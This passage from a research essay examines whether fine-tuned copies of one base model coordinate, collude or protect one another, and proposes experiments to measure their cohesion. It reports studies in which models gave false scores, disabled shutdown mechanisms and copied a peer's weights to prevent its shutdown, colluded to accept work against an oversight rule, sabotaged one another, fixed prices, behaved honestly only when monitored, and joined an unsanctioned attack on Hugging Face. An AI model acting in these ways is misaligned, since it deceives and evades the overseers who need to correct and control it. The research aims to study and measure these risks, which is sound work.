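In further runs, Tan and colleagues told the copies about one another. One version of the prompt mentioned "other instances of the same agent", and the other mentioned "copies of you" with the same weights and instructions. With four Gemma copies, the collusion rate was 18 points higher under the second version than under the first, and with eight it was 11 points higher. With 16 or more copies, the difference was never more than 5 points.

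Under both versions, Gemma put 91 to 95 per cent of its first-round notes on one title. Being told about copies with the same weights therefore changed how often the copies posted but had little effect on which title they chose. The effect on posting also depended on the group size they were told. In groups of four, the second version raised posting by 21 points when it gave the true number of copies, but by only about 5 when it claimed there were 64.

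The two-player studies also found little benefit from telling models that their partner was an identical copy. In Ballestero and colleagues' study, this raised agreement by only 1.7 percentage points, and in the cat-and-dog game it made coordination worse. The information apparently helps only if the model already has a consistent answer that both copies can give.

### Would siblings still find each other?

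None of these experiments tests siblings fine-tuned separately under controlled conditions, and no published test that does so has been found. Tan and colleagues mixed only separately released models, and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B cannot be siblings because they have different numbers of weights. Ballestero and colleagues included Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning, which Microsoft made from Phi-4, but these are a model and its successor rather than two specialists trained for different jobs.

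Sibling copies would probably match more often than Qwen and Gemma did, since they start with the same habits. But matching on the quiz depends on details of style that fine-tuning can easily change. A coding copy that has learned to name files in lower case with underscores might look for a page under a filename that no legal copy would choose. Sibling copies may also diverge most on unfamiliar choices, as the 100 BERT models described earlier did when tested on sentences that exposed their shortcuts.

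Differences in the prompt can lead copies to make different choices even if their weights are identical. When Tan and colleagues removed one irrelevant state from the notes of Qwen3-8B copies in two-player games, the most common title's share of all titles rose from 46.5 to 61.5 per cent. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies agreed less often when given different personas. A company's coding and legal copies would normally differ in both instructions and weights, so a test would have to vary instructions and weights separately to show how much of any mismatch came from fine-tuning.

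Prompts can also lead different models to the same choice. Hayler and colleagues gave models from different developers the same short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, and the models consistently removed the wall in the cat-and-dog game. If a company gives all its fine-tuned copies the same general instructions, it may restore some of the agreement they lost through separate training, even if it doesn't intend to.

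## How do copies treat one another when they interact?

Copies that can settle on the same choice may still not help each other. They might cooperate because models favour similar models, but a shared reward or a history of working together could also lead to cooperation, even between models with different weights. So far, experiments support these last two explanations more than the first.

### Do models recognise and favour their own kind?

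Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models could recognise their own summaries better than chance and tended to score them higher than others. When the researchers fine-tuned models to recognise their own text better, this preference grew. A model with this bias might approve a copy's poor work because it favours the style, even if it has no goal of helping the copy.

Knowing that a partner is a copy could also give a model a reason to cooperate. In a public goods game, each player can keep its points or contribute them to a common pot, which is multiplied and split equally. With two players and a multiplier of 1.6, a player gets back only 0.8 points per point it contributes, so a selfish player contributes nothing. But if the partner is a copy that will make the same choice, each player gets back 1.6 points for every point they both contribute, so even a selfish player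 does best by contributing everything.

*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) describes repeated games of this kind in which models were told they were playing against either themselves or "another AI agent". The description changed contributions in five or six of nine prompt combinations. In the first of two studies, the change was at most four points. Models asked to be selfish contributed more to a supposed copy, which is consistent with the game's arithmetic. When asked to pursue the common good, most contributed less to a supposed copy.

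The supposed copies were different models. GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played against Qwen3, so the label alone was enough to change behaviour. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) proposes that a model gives behavioural evidence of self-awareness if it plays differently against opponents described as "like you". But a model can respond to that description without recognising anything about its opponent.

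### Do models protect one another from shutdown?

In 2026, researchers led by Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that models would break rules to stop another model from being shut down. Their paper, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, covers eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In each test, a model had to grade a peer's work or manage the server that held the peer's weights, and doing the job honestly would lead to the peer's shutdown. Nobody asked the model to save the peer, but all eight sometimes tried to, by giving false scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying the weights to another server.

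In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Kahn (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had worked well with the peer. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal.

These results do not show that models favour their copies. The main comparison varied the peer's record as a colleague, with trust scores of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, but not how closely the peer was related to the critic. Critics protected peers with poor records too, though less often. In a refusal quoted in Cierra's *When AI Models Form Alliances*, Gemini 3 called the model it was protecting "Gemini Agent 2", but that name is not evidence that the two models shared weights.

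A later replication weakens the idea of solidarity among AI systems. It confirmed that a better working record generally led to more protection for the AI peer. It also tested a version in which the peer was a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, critics misbehaved about as much to protect the person as to protect the AI. The replication used only 50 runs per condition and tried the human version in just one of the original settings, so it could have missed a small difference.

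Song told Kahn that her team does not know why the models behave this way. Possible explanations include role play and an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training. The tests may have encouraged role play because their fictional company, OpenBrain, had the same name as the one in *AI 2027*. Google DeepMind had found that models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves when prompts did not stress the importance of their goal. Song said her team's prompts contained no such language.

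The replication also tested OLMo 3 7B after three successive stages of fine-tuning. The combined rate of four kinds of misbehaviour hardly changed (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 per cent). But the rate of copying the peer's weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent, while the rate of behaving honestly only when monitored rose from 0.7 to 5.0 per cent. Siblings might therefore share a tendency to protect peers but act on it in different ways, and a test for one kind of misbehaviour could miss the others.

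These results suggest that when a company has one copy check another's work, a good working relationship between the two could be as much of a risk as their common base model. Replacing the checker with an unrelated model would not remove the risk from the relationship if the new checker could read the same record of past collaboration.

### Does collusion survive a change of partner?

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested what happens when one member of a colluding pair is replaced. Two agents repeatedly checked short programs and accepted or rejected each other's work. The rule allowed an agent to accept only if it had seen its partner's complete log. The logs ran to at least 2,000 characters, but messages could hold only 200, so following the rule meant rejecting everything. Accepting usually earned more, because an agent received 10 points for each verdict that matched the true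 quality of the work.

Pairs of GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite learned to accept summaries instead. Cahyono counted collusion as established once both agents had accepted in two episodes. For each model, he saved 15 histories that met this criterion, which he could then restart under different conditions.

He replaced a partner by erasing one agent's memory, so the newcomer had exactly the same weights as the colluder beside it. With the reward switched off, the GPT-6-Luna colluder still accepted 73 per cent of the time, the DeepSeek colluder 99 per cent and the Gemini colluder 56 per cent. The newcomers never accepted. Identical copies doing the same task thus applied the rule differently because only one remembered the past.

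When the reward continued, the newcomers learned to accept and collusion often returned. It also returned when the newcomer was a different model. The table shows how often the pair colluded at least twice in the next five episodes. The figures in brackets are for pairs of the same models in which both agents started without memories.

| Remaining colluder | GPT-6-Luna newcomer | DeepSeek newcomer | Gemini newcomer |
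|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 50% (13%) | 80% (33%) | 40% (7%) |
| DeepSeek | 93% (60%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (80%) |
| Gemini | 47% (13%) | 100% (60%) | 87% (27%) |

Averaged over the three colluders, collusion returned in 79 per cent of runs when the newcomer was the same model as the colluder and 77 per cent when it was a different one. The newcomer's readiness to accept collusion mattered more than whether it was the same model. For example, a GPT-6-Luna colluder resumed collusion more often with DeepSeek than with another GPT-6-Luna.

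The GPT-6-Luna colluders also took little notice of who their partner was. When Cahyono told them that a new agent with no memory of earlier episodes had replaced their partner, they still accepted 73 per cent of the time. None of the reasons they gave for their 146 verdicts mentioned the replacement.

Erasing both agents' memories when the reward stopped ended collusion in every history, but erasing only the past chat, the private reflections or the reasons for past verdicts usually did not. When agents were only told that the reward had stopped, DeepSeek pairs still colluded in 100 per cent of episodes, Gemini pairs in 97 per cent and GPT-6-Luna pairs in 56 per cent.

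These agents had adapted to a rule that nobody could satisfy, rather than plotting against their overseers. When Cahyono let them send complete logs, they accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. The experiment covers only one game and only pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes. Still, a common reward and a remembered habit produced the lasting cooperation that, in some threat models, comes from shared weights. None of the agents were fine-tuned siblings, but if unrelated models can resume collusion this easily, siblings probably can too.

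### How do groups of Claude agents behave?

Three instances of one Claude model came into conflict despite having identical weights in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began disabling one another's accounts and stopping one another's programs.

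Over 120 runs per model, Claude Mythos 5 agents ended these conflicts with a truce in 98 per cent of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In successful truces, the agents realised that the others had conflicting orders and were not simply hostile, cleaned up their own sabotage and asked a person to decide.

Some Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to see which version of the program ran best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losing agents then gave up their own assignments. This ended the conflict, but it also meant that the agents had decided among themselves whose instructions to follow.

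The experiment bears on Kulveit's comparison of opposed copies to one person's hands fencing with toothpicks. The copies shared one set of weights but had separate prompts and machines, and their fight was real enough that some locked others out. Because every group used a single model, the experiment does not show whether unrelated models would have fought more or less.

In other tests, the copies' similarity caused problems. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, the agents all betrayed at once even though they could talk, which lowered their rewards. Copies that always choose alike would do best by cooperating, but choosing alike doesn't ensure that they cooperate.

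Copies that act alike can be at a disadvantage when the reward goes to those who differ from the majority. In the Minority Game, players choose between two options, and those who pick the less popular one win. If six of 11 players always make the same choice, they are in the majority every round and lose. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) reports a small pilot with 11 agents in which a single Gemini 3.1 Pro agent did slightly better than copies of the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With two or three copies of Pro, that advantage disappeared, and six copies lost to the five weaker agents. The pattern is tentative because the pilot had only one to three runs per condition.

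Similarity can also make it easier for copies to fix prices. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost them all the same, with each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Each agent had a selfish reason to avoid a price war, so loyalty between copies isn't needed to explain the result.

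The agents were less good at pooling what they knew. In one test, four copies had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one of them knew favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 copies chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The copies could understand one another's messages, but they did not share the decisive facts or did not give them enough weight.

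Cooperation was even harder when one agent's work depended on that of others. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 wrote many changes that conflicted and never entered the final program. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflict by staying out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted. The finished games were poor whichever model made them. Giving the agents roles or a chief executive made little difference.

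Copies did better when the work divided easily. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in open-source software, and individual agents learned to specialise. Agents working independently found 21 with about a quarter of the computation. In the parts of the code that both methods searched, they found about the same number of flaws per unit of computation. But only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the methods largely complemented each other.

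### Did OpenAI's agents cooperate because they were copies?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were instances of one internal research model, so most probably had identical weights. Nearly all the others were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

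The agents also had strong reasons to cooperate that did not depend on their weights. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended and wanted to know how the test would score them. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scoring and 21 mentioned helping peers or the group. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations, which may also have contributed.

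Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, which a copy that cared only about its own score would normally refuse to do. But several of these volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances, so the sacrifice may have seemed small.

On the board, 500 agents did not join the attack, probably in large part because many were not active there while it was spreading. Of the 533 that were active then, more than 90 per cent took part. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious. Another continued but avoided actions it thought posed serious ethical risks. Nearly all the agents ran the same model, so these differences probably came more from what each had read and done, or from chance, than from different weights.

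Sharing the same weights did not let the agents reliably identify one another. After one accidentally posed as another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. The agents also sometimes got in one another's way, despite rules for taking turns with shared equipment.

Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it studied. Its account may therefore make the agents seem more altruistic or better coordinated than they were.

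### What does a copy regard as itself?

How a copy treats another may also depend on which identity it adopts. In the experiments in *The Artificial Self*, models generally preferred coherent identities, but different models tended towards different ones. A model that identifies with its persona might consider a fine-tuned copy that shares the persona to be itself, while one that identifies with its current conversation would see even an identical copy as someone else.

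In the shutdown experiments, models seem to have treated the peer as a partner rather than as part of themselves. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials with a peer present, compared with 1 per cent alone. One reason Gemini 3 Flash gave for staying on was that its peer would otherwise have no partner.

OpenAI's agents often grouped themselves by task. They called another agent with the same assignment an "exact duplicate", although most of the agents on the board ran the same model. When one agent was running low on resources, it gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task, and the newcomer called it "my predecessor". In a company that gives each fine-tuned copy a different job, copies that think this way might feel closest to whichever agent does the same work, even if that agent was built on a different base model.

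A copy may also have reasons to distrust an agent that presents itself as another copy. *The Artificial Self* points out that people can copy, edit or simulate an AI without its knowledge, so it faces different strategic choices from a person with the same goals. If the company's legal copy receives a proposal that appears to come from the coding copy, it may be unable to tell whether the message is genuine, comes from an altered version or is part of a test. Knowing how the coding copy usually thinks would help it judge whether the proposal was in character, but anyone with the coding copy's weights could produce an in-character message.

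## How could the cohesion of a family of copies be measured?

Most experiments so far compare a copy with its base, run many instances of one model, or mix models from different developers. To measure cohesion, researchers would need to take fine-tuned copies of one base model that differ in known ways and test them against one another. The experiment proposed here combines methods that are already used separately.

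### A proposed experiment

Researchers could fine-tune copies of one open-weight base model for three jobs: programming, contract law and customer support. For each job, they would train one copy with full fine-tuning on examples, one with a LoRA adapter on the same examples, and one with reinforcement learning. Repeating every combination with a second random seed would give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 training runs. They could save each copy after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples to measure how cohesion changes with the amount of training.

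At each dose, the 18 siblings form 153 pairs:

| How the two siblings differ | Pairs at each dose | What these pairs measure |
|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 9 | Chance differences between runs |
| Method | 36 | The effect of the training method |
| Job | 36 | The effect of specialisation |
| Job and method | 72 | Both effects together |

The same number of examples may specialise one copy more than another, so the researchers should also record how much each copy has improved at its own job.

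The 153 pairs are not independent, because each sibling appears in 17 of them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, faced the same problem when they compared pairs from the same and different model families. To test whether a difference could be due to chance, they shuffled the family labels of whole models, so that all of a model's pairs changed together. Shuffling the siblings' job labels would provide the same test here.

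The closest published design is in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 75 base models with a billion weights each and gave two copies of each the same safety training, with the examples in a different order. They then measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 harmful requests. The average correlation of these rates across the requests was 0.984 for two models made from the same base, 0.811 for models whose bases came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 when the pretraining data also differed.

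### What should a score be compared with?

A raw score means little by itself. Two siblings might agree 60 per cent of the time when identical copies agree 65 per cent of the time, or when any two models would agree 60 per cent of the time. Each measure therefore needs a ceiling, which is the score of two identical copies, and a floor, which is the score of a sibling paired with an unrelated model of equal ability. Normalised cohesion is then

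(sibling score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

It is 1 if siblings are as close as identical copies and 0 if they are no closer than unrelated models.

The page titles in Tan and colleagues' wiki game can illustrate this. Two Gemma copies matched with probability 0.64, and a Gemma copy matched a Qwen copy with probability 0.054. If two siblings made from Gemma matched with an invented probability of 0.35, their normalised cohesion would be

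(0.35 − 0.054) / (0.64 − 0.054) ≈ 0.51.

Fine-tuning would have preserved about half of the advantage that identical copies have over unrelated models. This is only an illustration, because the comparison requires models of equal ability and the Qwen model was much smaller than Gemma.

The ceiling depends on the base. Two copies of that Qwen model matched with a probability of only 0.30, so with Qwen as the base, a sibling score of 0.35 would give a cohesion of 1.20. A result above 1 is possible because fine-tuning can make both siblings more predictable than their base. To prevent this, the researchers could measure how often each sibling matches an identical copy of itself and use the average as the ceiling, since two siblings can't match each other more often than that.

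The floor matters just as much, because an unrelated model that is too weak would lower it and make the siblings look closer than they are. Accurate models tend to make similar mistakes whoever built them. The unrelated model should also receive the same fine-tuning for the same jobs. A stricter floor would come from a model with the same architecture and pretraining data but a separate pretraining run, as in Chang and colleagues' comparison. They corrected their correlations for sampling noise, so identical copies should score about 1. Their models from one base had a cohesion of 0.93 with the ordinary floor and 0.92 with the stricter one. But those models had all learned the same thing, and siblings with different jobs might score much lower.

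Normalised scores become unreliable when the ceiling and floor are close together. With a ceiling of 0.60 and a floor of 0.55, an error of 0.02 in the sibling score changes the normalised score by 0.4. Researchers should therefore also publish the raw ceiling, floor and sibling scores.

### Which five scores?

| Property | Measure | What a fall would show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|---|
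| Weights | Height of the loss barrier between two siblings | Averaging their weights would damage the result | That they behave differently or could not work together |
| Output distributions | Agreement on answers, corrected for accuracy | They make different mistakes | That they want different things |
| Representations | How well a probe trained on one sibling works on the other | Monitoring tools need refitting for each sibling | That either sibling has lost the information |
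| Values | Correlation between their choices on dilemmas and harmful requests | They would decide some cases differently | Which of them is better aligned, or whether they would bargain |
| Coordination | Probability of choosing the same page title without contact | They are more likely to need a channel or an earlier plan | That they would fail once they could communicate |

An unrelated model with a different architecture has no corresponding weights to average, and a probe may not fit its activity, so the measures for weights and representations need the stricter kind of floor. DataDecide, a public collection with three pretraining runs for each of 25 datasets, includes small models suited to this. Chang and colleagues took their base models from it.

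The values score should compare siblings' responses prompt by prompt, because two copies can both refuse 90 per cent of harmful requests and still comply with different ones. Siblings can also conflict when their indexical preferences match, for example when each wants a resource for itself, so some of the dilemmas should involve something that only one of the two can have.

Averaging the five scores would hide the differences that matter most. Suppose, hypothetically, that a family scores 0.95 for weights, 0.90 for outputs, 0.90 for representations, 0.15 for values and 0.90 for coordination. The average is 0.76. These siblings could easily coordinate without a communication channel, but their values would often favor different actions. If the values and coordination scores were swapped, the average would still be 0.76, but the siblings would have similar values and need a communication channel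 to coordinate, and overseers could monitor that channel.

Averaging over pairs can mislead in the same way. If the coding and support copies score 0.9 with each other and each scores 0.3 with the legal copy, the average of 0.5 describes none of the pairs.

### When is agreement more than shared accuracy?

Two good models agree on most questions because both are usually right. Suppose two fine-tuned copies each answer 900 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Both will be right on about 810 questions and wrong on about 10, and they will choose the same wrong answer on about three of those 10. They should therefore agree on about 813 questions by chance. If they agree on 820, accuracy explains nearly all of their agreement.

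Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, make this correction with a measure called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. In its simpler form, which uses only the models' chosen answers, it is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the observed rate of agreement. The rate expected by chance is

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1),

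where a₁ and a₂ are the models' accuracies and k is the number of options. The two siblings in the example score

(0.820 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813) ≈ 0.04.

Two weaker models might each get 500 questions right and agree on 600. Chance would produce about 333 agreements, so they would score 0.40. They agree less often than the first pair, but their mistakes are far more alike.

The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities that the models give to every option. The observed agreement becomes the average over questions of

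p₁(A)p₂(A) + p₁(B)p₂(B) + …,

and a₁ and a₂ become the average probabilities given to the right answer. Identical copies do not automatically score 1 on this version. If both give the right answer a probability of 0.8 on every two-option question, the observed and expected agreement are both 0.68, and the score is 0. This is a good reason to measure the ceiling instead of assuming it.

Goel and colleagues considered common measures of the distance between probability distributions, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. These distances shrink as models become more accurate, because both models put more probability on the right answer. Copies of one base model could therefore seem to become more alike just because they had improved.

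A simpler measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that pairs of models on one public leaderboard did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On another leaderboard, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models. A text-only Llama model and a related Llama that also handles images agreed on 97 per cent of the questions they both got wrong.

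Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. An apparently unrelated model might therefore be a poor choice for the floor. Researchers can check open-weight models for common descent using the weight tests described earlier, but these would miss a model that had only learned from another's outputs.

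Even after correcting for accuracy, models can seem to agree more than chance would predict because they find the same questions hard. Suppose half of a four-option test is easy and half is hard, and two independent models get every easy question and 60 per cent of the hard ones right. CAPA would give them about 0.15, even though only the difficulty of the questions links their answers. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, estimated the difficulty of each question from the answers of 72 models. When they allowed for difficulty, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some of it became negative.

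Correcting for question difficulty could also hide a family's cohesion if researchers estimate difficulty only from sibling models. When Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models no longer seemed correlated, because the method treated their common mistakes as signs of hard questions. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. Researchers should therefore include many unrelated models when they estimate difficulty.

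A fall in error agreement may also have little practical value. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read how 15 models judged true and false claims. In one version of the test, errors had a correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. A company that uses one model to check another from the same family might therefore gain more from a more accurate checker than from a less closely related one.

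### What could distort the results?

Prompt wording can make unrelated models fail together. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested models on groups of four prompts that required the same skill. In groups where at least three models failed, the prompt with the most failures accounted for 61 per cent of them on average, compared with the 43 per cent expected if each model's failures had fallen on prompts at random. In one group, 15 of 18 models failed the same prompt.

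Wording affects coordination too. When Tan and colleagues removed the rule against sharing answers, Qwen3-8B copies chose matching titles almost twice as often, while Gemma copies matched less often. The researchers should therefore use several wordings and formats, including some that no sibling was trained on, and measure the ceiling and floor separately for each. They should also build the test twice. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) repeated an earlier coordination experiment and found the same general pattern, but GPT-5.4-mini's coordination rate, originally 26 of 49 trials, was 28 percentage points lower in the replication.

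The values score is vulnerable to what Apollo Research (2026) calls evaluation awareness, in which a model distinguishes a test from real use and adapts its behaviour. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, frontier models can already make this distinction very reliably. Siblings could look more alike than they are if both treat the prompts as a test, or less alike if only one does. Prompts taken from real use would help. It would also help to record how often each sibling mentions being tested and to compare its answers with and without those mentions.

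Most large models have learned from much of the same public text, so the floor will often be well above zero. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that the per-question accuracy of vision-language models had a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. If the floor is 0.53 and identical copies would score 1, the normalised cohesion within a family is only 0.30. Testing models on invented facts and on questions written after their training would reduce the influence of shared text.

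Results from small models may not hold for the most capable ones. Chang and colleagues found that sharing a pretraining run made a similar difference at 150 million, 300 million and a billion weights, but all three sizes are tiny by current standards. The researchers could repeat the experiment at several sizes and look for a trend. For closed models, outsiders with access to a fine-tuning service could measure values and coordination, but they would need the developer's help to compute the weights and representations scores.

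### How could researchers test copies that keep learning?

A single test before release is enough only if the copies do not change afterwards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as training a model, freezing its weights, evaluating it and then deploying it. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that evaluators should instead track how a system's behaviour changes over time. A system can learn within a session, from notes kept between sessions, or through changes to its parameters.

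They propose sandboxes in which a system works through many sessions with simulated users. At regular intervals, the evaluators pause its learning and test it again. For a family of copies, the evaluators could run ten instances of each sibling, give each instance a different history, and measure all five scores at every pause.

The ceiling then needs more thought, because instances that were identical at release may diverge. A pair of frozen copies would keep the original ceiling. The researchers should also compare instances of the same sibling that have had different experiences. If two legal copies drift apart as quickly as a legal copy and a coding copy do, experience is separating the copies more than their original jobs are. If the company collects what every instance learns and updates one central model, the instances may hardly separate.

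Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest using the sandbox records to train monitors that forecast how a system will change. A monitor for a family could warn that two copies' values would probably diverge within the next hundred sessions, in time for the company to pause their learning or restore an earlier version.

Forecasts from sandbox tests may fail if tiny differences in experience grow into large differences in behaviour. They may also fail if the system has several stable patterns of behaviour and the tests do not reach all of them. A single pair of copies that separates is therefore enough to prove that separation is possible, but the tests cannot rule it out, however many pairs stay together.

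### Which results would support the collective assumption?

The researchers should decide how to interpret the scores before they see them, as Chang and colleagues did with their predictions. They could reasonably count a normalised score above 0.8 as strong cohesion and one below 0.2 as barely above the floor. These thresholds are arbitrary, but fixing them in advance would stop anyone from choosing them to suit the results.

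The assumption would gain most support if the values and coordination scores both stayed above 0.8 at the doses companies use, including between siblings with different jobs. The result would also have to hold with unfamiliar prompts and against the stricter floor. A fall in the weights score alone would weaken only the idea that copies can pool their skills by averaging their weights.

If agreement on values fell steeply after only a little fine-tuning, that would count against the assumption that alignment is correlated across siblings. If pairs trained for different jobs diverged while pairs that differ only in their random seed stayed close, specialisation would be the likely cause. If the seed-only pairs diverged too, the case against the assumption would be stronger, because even two copies trained for the same job could not be relied on to agree.

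If the copies score high on shared values but near the minimum on coordination, that would support a weaker version of the assumption that they remain a collective, in which they usually have to communicate before they act together. If they score low on shared values but high on coordination, any joint plan would depend on a bargain between them.

Researchers should also compare each copy with the base model, because the copies' values could all have shifted in the same direction. Strong cohesion would therefore not mean that the copies were safe.

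The comparison with the unrelated model tests whether a common base matters. If the coding copy is as close to a coding model made from another base as it is to its sibling fine-tuned for legal work, its job explains as much of its behaviour as its origin does. A threat model that counts copies by their base model would then group them wrongly.
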